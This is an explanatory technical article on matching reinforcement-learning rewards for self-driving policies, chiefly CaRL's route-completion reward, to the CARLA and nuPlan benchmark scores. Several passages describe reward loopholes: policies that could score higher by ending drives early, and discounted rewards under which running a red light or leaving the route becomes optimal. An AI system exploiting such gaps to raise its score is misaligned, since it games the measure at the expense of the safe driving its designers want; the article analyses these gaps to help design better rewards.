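# Matching the optimum of a driving reward to the benchmark score: finite total reward and terminal penalties

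## How a driving policy is trained and how it is scored

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. In research on self-driving cars, the program steers a simulated car, a formula assigns a number to every moment of the drive, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total. Researchers then compare the finished programs by their scores on a public benchmark, which uses a different formula. A program can therefore reach a high total in training but get a mediocre benchmark score. Designers would like the program with the highest possible training total to also have the highest possible benchmark score. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) made this an explicit principle for their driving program of the same name.

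### Policies, rewards and returns

The program is a policy, which is a rule that maps what the car observes to an action. In CaRL it is a neural network with about 2 million parameters. Its input is a top-down picture of the road, showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, along with a few readings such as the car's speed. The simulator provides the picture directly, so the network never has to find a pedestrian in a camera image. The network outputs a steering value and a second value for either throttle or brake. During training on CARLA, the simulator used for most of CaRL's results, the policy chooses ten actions per simulated second.

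After each action, the simulator moves the world forward by one time step and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number for that step alone. This repeats until the drive ends, and the whole run is called an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average return. Jaeger and Geiger (2023) explain in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm only needs samples of the reward, not a smooth formula whose slope it can follow. This matters for driving because much of what people care about, such as whether the car hit anything, has a yes-or-no answer.

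In practice most algorithms maximise a slightly different sum, in which later rewards count for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, once for every step of delay. Seen from step *t*, with *N* as the last step, the quantity to maximise is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{N} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

CaRL uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99. At ten steps per second, a reward seven seconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts about a quarter of one per cent as much. Discounting makes the training signal less noisy. The same action in the same situation can lead to very different returns because of other road users and the policy's own later mistakes, and giving little weight to the distant future reduces this variation. Jaeger and Geiger warn that discounting biases the solution. In chess, for example, with a reward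 only for winning, a player trained with discounting prefers a quick win to a slow one. Jaeger and colleagues rely on the same effect to make their car hurry, because their reward formula does not itself reward arriving sooner.

An episode can end because of an event, such as a crash, or because time runs out, and the training algorithm has to treat the two differently. If an event ends the episode, the final state is called a terminal state. The algorithm counts all rewards after it as zero, so a car that crashes a third of the way along its route loses whatever it would have earned on the rest. A time limit ends the episode even though nothing has happened to the car. If the algorithm counted later rewards as zero here too, the policy would learn that a good position on the road is worthless.

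The usual remedy is to stop the simulation and estimate the rest of the return with the value function, a second network that predicts how much return the policy will still collect from a given state. Some time limits do end the reward, though, and the network cannot predict them from the observation alone. For those, Jaeger and Geiger recommend adding the remaining time to the observation. CaRL supplies it only to the value function.

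Both kinds of ending appear in a copy of an earlier driving program, Think2Drive, that Jaeger and colleagues built for comparison. A collision, running a red light, missing a stop sign or a detour of more than 15 metres terminates the episode. Coming within 10 metres of the destination or standing practically still for 100 seconds only cuts it off.

CaRL trains its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy drives in many simulators at once, and PPO then makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the value function predicted, and less likely if the return was lower. PPO limits each adjustment so that the new policy stays close to the one that collected the data. After a few passes over the data, it discards them and collects more.

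### The CARLA driving score

CARLA is an open-source simulator with three-dimensional towns, and its public leaderboard is one of the standard tests for driving programs. The car must follow a set route through traffic and past staged hazards, such as another car running a red light. Jaeger and colleagues use a version called longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, with 5 to 21 hazards on each.

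The main metric is the driving score (DS). For each route it multiplies route completion (RC), the percentage of the route that the car covered, by an infraction factor *P*:

$$DS = RC \times P$$

*P* starts at 1 and shrinks with every recorded violation, so 100 is the highest possible score. The leaderboard has used two rules for the shrinking. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each type of infraction *j* has a coefficient *p*, and the factor is the product of the coefficients, one for each time an infraction occurs:

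$$P = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

where *n* is the number of infractions of that type. In March 2025 CARLA moved to version 2.1, because teams had found that they could score higher by letting a drive end early than by finishing it. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, each type has a weight *c*, and the weighted count goes into a denominator:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j\, n_j}$$

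| Infraction | Coefficient in 2.0 | Weight in 2.1 | *P* in 2.1 after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running out of time in a hazard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
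| Driving much slower than traffic | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at most | 0.71 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42 under 2.0 and 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or about 47.6, under 2.1. A single infraction lowers the score by nearly the same amount under both rules, as the last column shows, but the difference grows with more infractions. A completed route with five vehicle collisions scores 7.8 under 2.0 and 22.2 under 2.1. CARLA advises against comparing results across the two versions. The driving scores in *CaRL* follow 2.0.

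A few hazards can block the car permanently, so the leaderboard frees it after four minutes and records a timeout. The speed check compares the car with nearby traffic at every quarter of the route. Under leaderboard 2.0, a car that crawls all the way can have its score multiplied by 0.70 up to four times, which would reduce an otherwise faultless drive from 100 to 24.

Driving off the road has no fixed coefficient. Instead, the leaderboard does not count route completion gained while the car is off the road. The list does not include speeding or harsh braking.

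Certain events shut a route down, and the car keeps the completion and the infractions it has at that point:

- The car strays more than 30 metres from the route.
- It takes no action for 180 simulated seconds.
- The simulator and the driving program lose contact for 60 seconds.
- The route as a whole takes too long.
- The driving program crashes with an error.

Collisions are not on this list. After hitting another car, the policy keeps driving, and further progress still raises its score, but at a lower rate.

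The final score is the average of the driving scores over all routes. It generally differs from the product of the average completion and the average infraction factor. Suppose a car finishes one route with *P* = 0.5 and covers half of another without infractions. Each route scores 50, so the average is 50, but multiplying the averages gives 75 × 0.75, or about 56. This is why readers often cannot recover a published driving score from its published components.

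### The nuPlan closed-loop score

CARLA's hazards are artificial, whereas nuPlan, the other benchmark in *CaRL*, starts from recordings of human drivers. In *Towards learning-based planning*, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) collected 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and built a simulator around it. The policy takes over from the human driver in a recorded scene. In the non-reactive mode, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the policy's car does. In the reactive mode, the other vehicles follow a simple car-following rule and can brake for the policy's car.

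Each scene lasts 15 seconds, or 150 steps at ten per second, even if the car reaches the end of its route sooner. After finishing its route, the car can earn nothing more, but it can still crash and lose everything it has earned.

The closed-loop score (CLS) has two parts. One is a product of four factors, which mostly act as pass-or-fail tests. The other is a weighted average of four driving qualities, with weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, write it as

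$$CLS = \prod_{m} s_m \times \frac{\sum_w k_w\, s_w}{\sum_w k_w}$$

where *s* is the score on a single term, *m* runs over the factors, *w* over the qualities, and *k* is a weight. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. The thresholds come from the documentation that nuPlan (2023) published with its software.

| Term | Role | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | factor | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, or several objects; 0.5 for one object such as a traffic cone; otherwise 1 |
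| Drivable area | factor | 0 if a corner of the car is ever more than 0.3 m outside; otherwise 1 |
| Driving direction | factor | 0 for moving more than 6 m against traffic within a second; 0.5 for more than 2 m; otherwise 1 |
| Making progress | factor | 0 below 20% of the human driver's progress; otherwise 1 |
| Time to collision | weight 5 | 0 if the car is ever within 0.95 s of a collision at current speed and heading; otherwise 1 |
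| Progress | weight 5 | the car's progress divided by the human's, at most 1 |
| Speed limit | weight 4 | falls from 1 towards 0 with the size and duration of speeding |
| Comfort | weight 2 | 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning rate ever leaves set bounds; otherwise 1 |

(One table in nuPlan's documentation also gives driving direction a weight of 5. The accompanying text treats it as a factor, as do the papers.)

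Suppose a car makes 90% of the human's progress, keeps its distance and obeys the speed limit, but brakes hard once. Its weighted average is (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 4 + 0) / 16, about 0.84, so it scores 84. If it also clips a traffic cone, it scores 42, and if it hits a cyclist, it scores 0.

The two benchmarks penalise different faults. CARLA penalises the policy when another car hits its car from behind, but nuPlan does not. CARLA also penalises running red lights and stop signs, which nuPlan's score leaves out. Only nuPlan scores comfort and compliance with the speed limit.

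CARLA and nuPlan also differ in whether a good drive can reach the top score. A faultless, brisk drive in CARLA scores 100. nuPlan measures progress against a human who often drove above the speed limit, and Dauner and colleagues point out that a car that obeys the limit can hardly match it. When Jaeger and colleagues moved the car exactly along the human's recorded path and replayed the other traffic, the human scored 96.4. They suspect that a policy could score slightly higher by speeding less. The metrics are still current. *ASSCG* (2026), on planning with large language models, describes the same closed-loop terms.

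### A score for the drive, a reward for the step

Both benchmarks compute their score once, after the drive is over, but the training algorithm needs a reward at every step. Jaeger and Geiger write that reinforcement learning in general needs an objective it can compute for each individual state.

A reward that is zero during the drive and equal to the whole benchmark score at the last step satisfies this trivially, because the undiscounted return then equals the score exactly. But such a reward is hard to learn from. At CaRL's average speed in CARLA, 16.4 km/h, a one-kilometre route takes about 2,200 decisions, and a single number at the end gives very little information about which of them were good. In Jaeger and Geiger's chess example, a player opens perfectly but blunders later and loses, and the algorithm penalizes the opening moves along with the blunder. Discounting makes this worse.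 With γ = 0.99, the final score would contribute less than a billionth of its value to the return at the first step of that route.

A more careful designer could keep a running driving score and use its change at each step as the reward. Those rewards also add up to the final score. But the right reward for an action then depends on the rest of the drive. Under the 2.0 rule, running a red light lowers the score by 30 points on a completed route that is otherwise clean, and by 18 points if the car has also hit a vehicle. If the car runs the light a tenth of the way along, it loses only 3 points immediately, and every later metre adds 30% less to the score. The policy would need a record of its past infractions in its observations to account for this. nuPlan has a more severe version of this problem, because one hard stop in the first second fails the comfort test for the whole scene, and later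 hard stops do not lower the score further.

So designers usually write a simpler formula, which immediately rewards progress or good position and penalises violations. This is much easier to learn from, but its sum is no longer the benchmark score. Jaeger and Geiger note that such substitutes can favour policies that are worse by the original objective, and can contain loopholes where some simple, useless behaviour gets a high return. Anyone who trains on a substitute therefore has to show separately that the policy with the highest return would also get the highest score.

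## What it means for a reward and a metric to agree

One policy can have both the highest return and the highest benchmark score even if the reward and the metric rank all the other policies differently. Whether this shared optimum is enough depends on how close training comes to it. In driving, training usually stops well short. CaRL's trained policy, for example, averages a driving score of 64 out of 100 on longest6 v2.

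### Four kinds of agreement

A reward can agree with a metric in four ways, from strongest to weakest:

1. Equal values: on every drive, the return equals the score.
2. Same ranking: one policy has a higher average return than another exactly when it has a higher average score.
3. Same best policies: the policies with the highest average return are exactly the policies with the highest average score.
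4. One-way agreement: every policy with the highest return also has the highest score, but some policies with the highest score earn a lower return.

If a reward and a metric give every policy the same value, they rank the policies the same way, and if they rank the policies the same way, they have the same best policies. Neither converse is true. The table below shows the driving scores of four policies under CARLA's 2.0 rule, on a route with no randomness, and their returns under four invented rewards.

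| Policy | Driving score | Equal values | Same ranking | Same best policies | One-way agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes cleanly within the speed limit | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Finishes cleanly but speeds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Finishes after hitting one vehicle | 60 | 60 | 98 | 30 | 30 |
| Covers half the route cleanly, then stops | 50 | 50 | 97 | 50 | 50 |

The "same ranking" reward puts policies in the same order as the driving score but doesn't preserve the gaps between them, so a policy with 98% of the highest return has a driving score of only 60. The "same best policies" reward puts the bottom two policies in the wrong order. The "one-way" reward also deducts points for speeding, which doesn't affect the driving score.

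A reward can rank individual drives correctly and still favour a policy with a lower average score. Suppose one policy always scores 60, while another scores 100 on half its drives and 10 on the rest, for an average of 55. A reward equal to the square of the score, divided by 100, ranks all drives correctly. But it gives the first policy an average return of 36 and the second 50.5, so training would favour the second.

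If the training algorithm always found a policy with the highest return, one-way agreement would be enough. That policy would have the best possible score, and it would not matter if other policies with the same score had lower returns. The reverse condition, that every policy with the highest score also has the highest return, is useless by itself. A reward that is always zero satisfies it, because every policy, including one that leaves the car parked, then has the same return.

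Real training stops below the optimum, and one-way agreement guarantees nothing about the score of a policy that isn't optimal. If the reward and the metric rank policies the same way, any change that raises the average return also raises the average score, though perhaps by very little. Equal values are better still, because a policy within five points of the best return is also within five points of the best score. In practice the ranking only has to hold among the policies that training is likely to produce.

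### What the sources recommend

Jaeger and colleagues' principle is that the reward and the metric should have the same global optimum. Their own reward agrees with the metric in only one direction, because it penalizes some things that the driving score doesn't, such as speeding. An otherwise clean drive above the speed limit scores 100 but earns less than the full return.

They cite the tutorial by Jaeger and Geiger for the principle. In the tutorial's looser wording, reinforcement learning gives users the freedom "to closely align training objectives with the desired outcome". The tutorial also includes an example of a shared optimum from image classification. The goal is accuracy, but the usual training objective is the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Both are highest when the network gives every correct label a probability of 1.

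That case also shows how easily two objectives can stop sharing an optimum. Suppose ten identical images are labelled "cat" six times and "dog" four times. No network can be right about all ten. Expected accuracy is highest if the network always answers "cat", while the expected logarithm is highest if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.6.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ask for more than a shared optimum. They advise that the return should, if possible, be "equivalent to the main performance metric used for evaluating learned policies". This applies to what they call the true reward, before the designer adds any hints to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. For shaping, they recommend methods with a safety guarantee. A common guarantee is policy invariance, which means that the hints don't change the set of optimal policies.

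Few designers had followed this advice. Of the 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used shaping and two more arguably did. One reward penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Such shaping can be hard to notice because it may speed up learning while lowering the best performance that training can reach.

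### Paying for each change in the score

Equal values are possible for the driving score if the designer pays the policy the change in the running score at every step. Write *D* for the running score, *RC* for route completion so far and *P* for the infraction factor so far. The reward for step *t* is then

$$r_t = D_{t+1} - D_t = P_{t+1}\,(RC_{t+1} - RC_t) \;-\; RC_t\,(P_t - P_{t+1})$$

The first term rewards new progress, scaled by the current infraction factor. The second subtracts part of the reward the car has already accumulated, and it is zero unless the car has just committed an infraction.

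Suppose a car hits another vehicle halfway along its route. Under the 2.0 rule its running score falls from 50 to 30, so the reward for that step is −20. Each later percentage point of the route is worth 0.6. If the car finishes without another infraction, it gains 30 more points, and its return is 50 − 20 + 30 = 60, the same as its driving score. The place of the collision changes when the policy pays but not how much:

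| Vehicle collision at | Earned before | Reward at the collision | Earned after | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the route | 10 | −4 | 54 | 60 |
| 50% of the route | 50 | −20 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% of the route | 90 | −36 | 6 | 60 |

Further infractions work the same way. If the car that crashed at 50% of the route also runs a red light at 80%, its score falls from 48 to 33.6. Each later percentage point of the route adds 0.42, so the car finishes with 42.

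The general proof takes one line. When the rewards are added up, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the last score and the first remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} (D_{t+1} - D_t) = D_N - D_0 = D_N$$

The starting score is zero, so the undiscounted return of every drive equals its driving score. If training samples routes in the same proportions as the benchmark, each policy's average return also equals its average driving score, so both measures rank policies the same way. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version of this result for objectives that are not sums of rewards. Adding suitable information to the state turns such a problem into an ordinary one with the same best policy, and imperfect policies also keep their returns.

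### What the exact conversion costs

The first drawback is that the state must hold extra information. Storing the whole history in the state always makes a history-dependent reward depend only on the current state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) avoids this growth, for a different problem, by storing one running factor per objective. The driving score doesn't require the full history either, because route completion and the infraction factor are enough.

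Under 2.0, past infractions multiply all later rewards by the same number, so the policy can choose the best action without a record of them, although the record matters for predicting the return. Under 2.1, past infractions can change the best action. For example, a car that has covered 65% of its route may be able to reach its exit only by scraping another vehicle, and the route ends if it misses the exit. With a clean record, it scores 65 if it misses the exit and 58.8 if it scrapes the vehicle and finishes. After two earlier vehicle collisions, those scores are 27.1 and 32.3, so scraping the vehicle becomes the better choice.

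Negative rewards are another drawback. The running score never falls below zero, so over a whole drive a moving car does at least as well as a parked one. Partway through the drive, however, stopping can be better than continuing. If a half-trained policy has covered half the route and is about to hit a vehicle and get stuck, continuing earns it −20 while stopping loses nothing, so it may learn to stop.

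Discounting is a bigger problem because it breaks even one-way agreement. At CaRL's average speed on a one-kilometre route, the car gains a percentage point of route completion about every 22 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, all its remaining progress is therefore worth at most about 4.6 points. Suppose the car meets a red light at an empty junction, 5% of the way along. Running the light immediately loses 1.5 points and reduces the value of later progress by 30%, leaving about 1.7 points. Waiting 20 seconds avoids the infraction, but the delay reduces the value of later progress to about 0.6 points. The policy with the highest discounted return therefore runs the light, which limits its driving score to at most 70.

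Giving the whole score as a reward at the last step preserves the same ranking without any negative rewards. With discounting, though, it fails even worse than rewarding each step. At constant speed the score grows in proportion to time while the discount shrinks it by 1% per step, so the discounted score peaks after about 100 steps. The best plan is therefore to end the drive about ten seconds in, for instance by leaving the route. This yields about 1.7 discounted points, whereas finishing the route yields less than a millionth of a point.

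An exact conversion can also be awkward to learn from when the metric has thresholds. If a car in nuPlan does everything else right, its running score jumps from 0 to 75 in a single step, when it reaches 20% of the human driver's progress, and the remaining 80% adds only 25 points.

A reward that agrees with the metric also has every flaw of the metric. CARLA replaced the 2.0 scoring rule because it created an incentive to end some drives early, and a policy trained on changes in the 2.0 score has that same incentive. It also has no reason to respect the speed limit or brake gently. Jaeger and Geiger advise developers to examine a trained model's behavior as well as its scores.

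### What a reward without memory can express

Most designers do not add such a record to the state. They use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which goals such a reward can express. They considered three ways of stating a goal: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of individual runs. For each, they proved that there are goals no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the current position. The four acceptable policies are always moving north, always moving south, always moving east and always moving west, but no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

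nuPlan's comfort test creates the same difficulty in driving. Imagine a scene with two junctions, where the car can brake smoothly or hard at each and does everything else perfectly. It scores 100 if it brakes smoothly twice. It scores 87.5 if it brakes hard once, and also if it brakes hard twice, because a single hard stop fails the test for the whole scene. Suppose the state at the second junction contains no trace of how the car braked at the first.

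If two hard stops give the same return as one, whichever junction it occurs at, then smooth braking must add nothing to the return at either junction. But then two smooth stops give no higher return than the other policies, and the reward no longer identifies the best policy. So no Markov reward reproduces nuPlan's ranking of these four policies, though a reward with the right optimum is easy to write by adding a positive reward for each smooth stop.

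Giving the reward a memory removes the obstacle. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example where the goal is to act differently in two situations, regardless of which action goes with which. No Markov reward can express the resulting ordering of policies, but a reward machine, which is a reward rule with a small internal memory of what has happened so far, can express it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise describes the restriction as applying to rewards that are Markov "with respect to the same state space".

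The same paper discusses another kind of counterexample from Abel and colleagues, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. A reward cannot distinguish such policies, but this is harmless here because a benchmark scores finished drives and cannot distinguish them either.

Inexpressible goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward fitted each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward. They also found an efficient procedure that either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, but it needs a finite environment with known dynamics, which CARLA is not. A goal can also have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, which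 matters for driving because the same reward has to work in every town.

Their results depend on how much agreement the designer demands. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must tie for the highest return. In a looser version, each acceptable policy must only earn a higher return than every unacceptable one, and some goals can be expressed only in this looser sense. One-way agreement is weaker still, requiring only that any policy with the highest return also has the highest score. If some policy without memory has the highest possible score, a Markov reward can always single it out by deducting a point whenever the car does something this policy would not.

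This recipe requires the designer to already know the best policy. Many driving rewards come close to it, but use a hand-written rule-based planner in place of the best policy. They reward the car for matching the planner's target speed and position. Jaeger and colleagues object that the planner's decisions are often suboptimal, which limits how well the trained policy can drive.

### Learned rewards and scores used as rewards

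Even the exact conversion does not work when a metric is not an average of scores for single drives. For example, the metric in a 2020 driving competition on the SMARTS simulator multiplied the share of missions completed without a serious infraction by a factor for average driving time, then added terms for distance travelled and for keeping to the middle of the lane. Because the metric multiplied two averages, it cannot be split into one score per drive.

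*Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) presents a method that learns the reward from the metric by alternating between two stages. In the first, a neural network assigns several rewards to each step, and the method adjusts the network until a formula applied to the average totals of these rewards reproduces the metric on recent batches of drives. In the second, PPO improves the policy using these rewards. The method then uses the new drives to correct the reward network.

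On the SMARTS task, the learned reward led to a higher score than the hand-written rewards of the competition's winner and runner-up. It also beat a version that learned a single reward number per step. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the metric can't be broken down into a sum. That is plausible, but a single number may also have been harder to learn. The method doesn't guarantee any of the four kinds of agreement, because it fits the metric only around the drives it has sampled. A much better policy might produce drives on which the fit is poor.

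A score doesn't have to be divided among steps if the policy makes only one decision. This is true in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a planned path of a few seconds, and some recent systems use its score directly as a reward. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-VLA*, trained a model that takes camera images and a navigation instruction and outputs a path for the next five seconds. In some scenes it writes an explanation first. The first version of NAVSIM's score resembles nuPlan's. It multiplies factors for collisions and for staying on the drivable area by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. The model outputs the whole path at once, so the reward can equal the score without a running total, and there are no later rewards to discount.

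Chen and colleagues still combined the driving score with other terms. In their reward, the score has a weight of 0.7, a geometry term 0.2, and a term for matching reference explanations 0.1. Output in the wrong format receives zero reward. The extra terms weaken the agreement between reward and metric, because the path with the highest total reward may not have the highest driving score.

The geometry and explanation terms nevertheless improved the benchmark score. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 88.5 on the second version of NAVSIM. Training on only the first version's score and the format check lowered this to 87.2. The car's progress score rose from 86.3 to 93.5, but it did worse on collisions, staying within the drivable area and time to collision. Adding the geometry term raised the overall score to 89.7, and the explanation term raised it further to 90.3.

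The reward used the first version of the benchmark's score and the test used the second, so this comparison does not show that the benchmark's own score makes a bad reward. Progress has 5/12 of the weight in the first version's average but only 5/16 in the second's. Chen and colleagues report the comparison only in second-version scores, so it is unclear whether the model trained on the driving score alone improved on the first version, which it was trained to maximise.

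## The route-completion reward and the argument that its best policy is a perfect drive

CaRL's reward gives the policy points in CARLA only for progress along the route. The rest of the formula either reduces those points or ends the drive. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the best policy for this reward completes its route without an infraction, and so also gets the best driving score. This is nearly right, but the published reward has no term for driving too slowly, and on many routes no car can earn the full 100 points.

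### The formula

At each time step the policy receives

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t \;-\; T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route the car covers in that step, not the running total. On a one-kilometre route, a car driving at 30 km/h covers 0.83 metres per step and earns 0.083 points. Each *p* is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the points for progress. *T* is the terminal penalty, deducted once when an infraction ends the episode.

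Six events end the episode:

| Event | Definition | *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | the car hits any object | 1 |
| Red light | the car enters an intersection while its light is red | 1 |
| Stop sign | the car crosses a stop sign without first slowing to 0 m/s | 0 |
| Off road | the car leaves the drivable area | 0 |
| Route deviation | the car strays more than 30 metres from the route | 0 |
| Blocked | the car does not exceed 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds | 0 |

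A terminal penalty of 1 equals the reward for only ten metres of a one-kilometre route. An infraction lowers the return mainly because the car can no longer earn the reward for the rest of the route. A car that drives perfectly until it hits another vehicle halfway along has a return of 49.

There are five soft penalties:

| Soft penalty | Factor | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 | one step |
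| Distance from the lane centre, outside intersections | falls evenly from 1 on the centreline to 0 on the lane marking | one step |
| Speeding | falls evenly from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it | one step |
| Time to collision | 0.5 | 500 steps |
| Comfort | 1 − 0.5 × *n*/6, where *n* is the number of comfort limits exceeded | 500 steps |

A one-step penalty applies while the car is breaking the rule. The other two continue for 50 seconds of simulated time after the violation.

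For the time-to-collision penalty, the simulator projects every road user forward for one second at constant speed and checks every 0.2 seconds whether the car's outline overlaps another. The comfort limits cover acceleration along and across the car's direction of travel, two measures of jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), and the speed and acceleration of turning. These limits are very loose in CARLA, where the car may brake at up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. Jaeger and colleagues had no human reference values for CARLA's vehicles, and they acknowledge that the resulting driving might be uncomfortable in a real car.

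The factors multiply. If a car drives 2 km/h above the speed limit (0.75), is 35 centimetres off-centre in a 3.5-metre lane (0.8), and recently exceeded one comfort limit (0.917), it earns 55% of the usual points for its progress.

The long durations let the reward penalise a car for actions it takes while barely moving. A car that has just braked to a standstill is making no progress, so a one-step penalty would not reduce its reward. At CaRL's average speed, the car covers about 23% of a one-kilometre route in 50 seconds, so a time-to-collision violation lowers the reward by about 11 points, and exceeding one comfort limit lowers it by about 2.

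The comfort factor never falls below 0.5, because an untrained policy constantly jerks the car around and would have nothing to learn from if that reduced its reward to zero.

The formula is still in use. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied it in *CLEAR* to a model that drives from camera images. They first trained the model to imitate expert drives, then used reinforcement learning to correct its planned path and speed.

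For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues changed several terms. Only collisions and leaving the drivable area end the episode, and collisions don't count while the policy's car is stationary. The car can be half a metre off-centre without penalty, the comfort limits are tighter, and comfort and time-to-collision penalties last until the end of the scene. There is also a survival bonus, because a nuPlan scene continues after the car has finished its route:

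$$r_t^* = (1-s)\, r_t + \frac{100\, s}{N}$$

With *s* = 0.6 and *N* = 150 steps, the car earns 0.4 points for every step it survives. Surviving the full scene earns 60 points and progress earns up to 40 more, so the maximum is still 100.

### Three design principles

Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for the design:

1. The total reward is finite, because a route contains only 100 percentage points of progress.
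2. The reward specifies what the car should do, not how to do it.
3. The reward has the same global optimum as the metric.

The second principle is against rewards that use a rule-based planner. In the paper's reproduction of Think2Drive, for example, hand-written rules calculate the target speed from the speed limit and the distance to the next red light, stop sign or vehicle. Roach, an earlier program trained with PPO, also has to follow the lane that a route planner chose in advance, and its episode ends if it strays 3.5 metres from it. If another car blocks the lane change at the planned point, Roach has to stop and wait, even on a highway.

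CaRL's 30-metre limit lets the policy choose its lane. Jaeger and colleagues found that the policy still followed the planned lane when that lane was visible, so they now show the planned route only inside intersections.

The lane-centre penalty fits the second principle less well, since it tells the car where in the lane to drive. Jaeger and colleagues say that without it the policy still learns to drive, but has no concept of lanes and its driving looks unnatural. The penalty does meet their definition of the principle, because it involves no rule-based planner, but the difference between "what" and "how" is a matter of degree.

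### The argument in four premises

Jaeger and colleagues defend the third principle in a few sentences. They say that a car earns the optimal reward by completing the route without infractions, and that this also gives the optimal driving score. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. No drive can have a return above 100.
2. A drive has a return of 100 only if it finishes the route without any penalty.
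3. Every such drive has a driving score of 100.
4. Some policy achieves such a drive on every route.

If all four premises are true, every policy with the highest return also has the highest driving score. By premises 1 and 4, the highest possible average return is 100, so a policy that reaches it must have a return of 100 on every drive. By premises 2 and 3, each of those drives scores 100.

The paper does not test each premise separately. The checks below are based on its published formula and penalty list, so they may miss terms that appear only in the training code. They ignore discounting until the end.

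The first premise holds because progress on a route adds up to at most 100 points, the soft penalties can only reduce those points, and the terminal penalty can only be subtracted. This assumes that the simulator counts each stretch of road once. If a car could reverse and earn points for the same stretch again, the reward would have no upper limit, but Jaeger and colleagues state that only 100 points are available in total.

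The second premise needs a small correction, because a soft penalty multiplies progress and so doesn't reduce the reward on a step without progress. Suppose another vehicle drives towards a stationary car and triggers the time-to-collision penalty. If the car stays still for 50 seconds, the penalty expires and the car can still earn the full 100 points. The blocked rule doesn't prevent this, because it only applies after 90 seconds.

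The driving score has no time-to-collision term, so the violation itself does not affect the third premise. But the wait may affect it, because CARLA penalises slow driving.

### Infractions missing from the reward

CARLA's 2.0 rule has a coefficient for each of eight infractions. CaRL's terminal events cover five of them: collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and static objects, running a red light and running a stop sign. They also deal with driving off the road. The limit of 30 metres for leaving the route is the same as CARLA's own. The other three infractions have no term in the published reward:

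| Infraction | Closest rule in CaRL | In longest6 v2? |
|---|---|---|
| Driving much slower than traffic | none in the reward; discounting favours speed | yes |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | none | probably not |
| Running out of time in a hazard | the episode ends after 90 seconds at a standstill | probably not |

The third premise is therefore false as stated. A car can drive far below the speed of traffic, finish its route and earn all 100 points, even though CARLA's speed checks could reduce its driving score to 24.

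The premise would have been closer to the truth on the first version of the leaderboard. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) explain in *PlanT 2.0* that the first version did not penalise slow driving, and that the second version introduced the check to force cars to drive faster.

The speed check is active in longest6 v2, since Jaeger and colleagues evaluate with the unmodified leaderboard code. They report a minimum-speed infraction figure of 1.71 for CaRL, the lowest of the programs they compare, and 7.67 for PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that drives more slowly. These figures show that the missing term affects real scores, but not how often the optimal policy would be too slow, because CaRL's trained policy is far from optimal.

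The other two infractions, failing to yield to emergency vehicles and timeouts, probably don't arise in this benchmark. Its routes date from the first leaderboard, and Gerstenecker and colleagues note that they don't include the hazards introduced in the second. CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* describes hazards of the older kind, such as losing control on a bad road surface or turning left across oncoming traffic. CARLA's release notes for the software that stages the hazards list the tests for both infractions as later additions.

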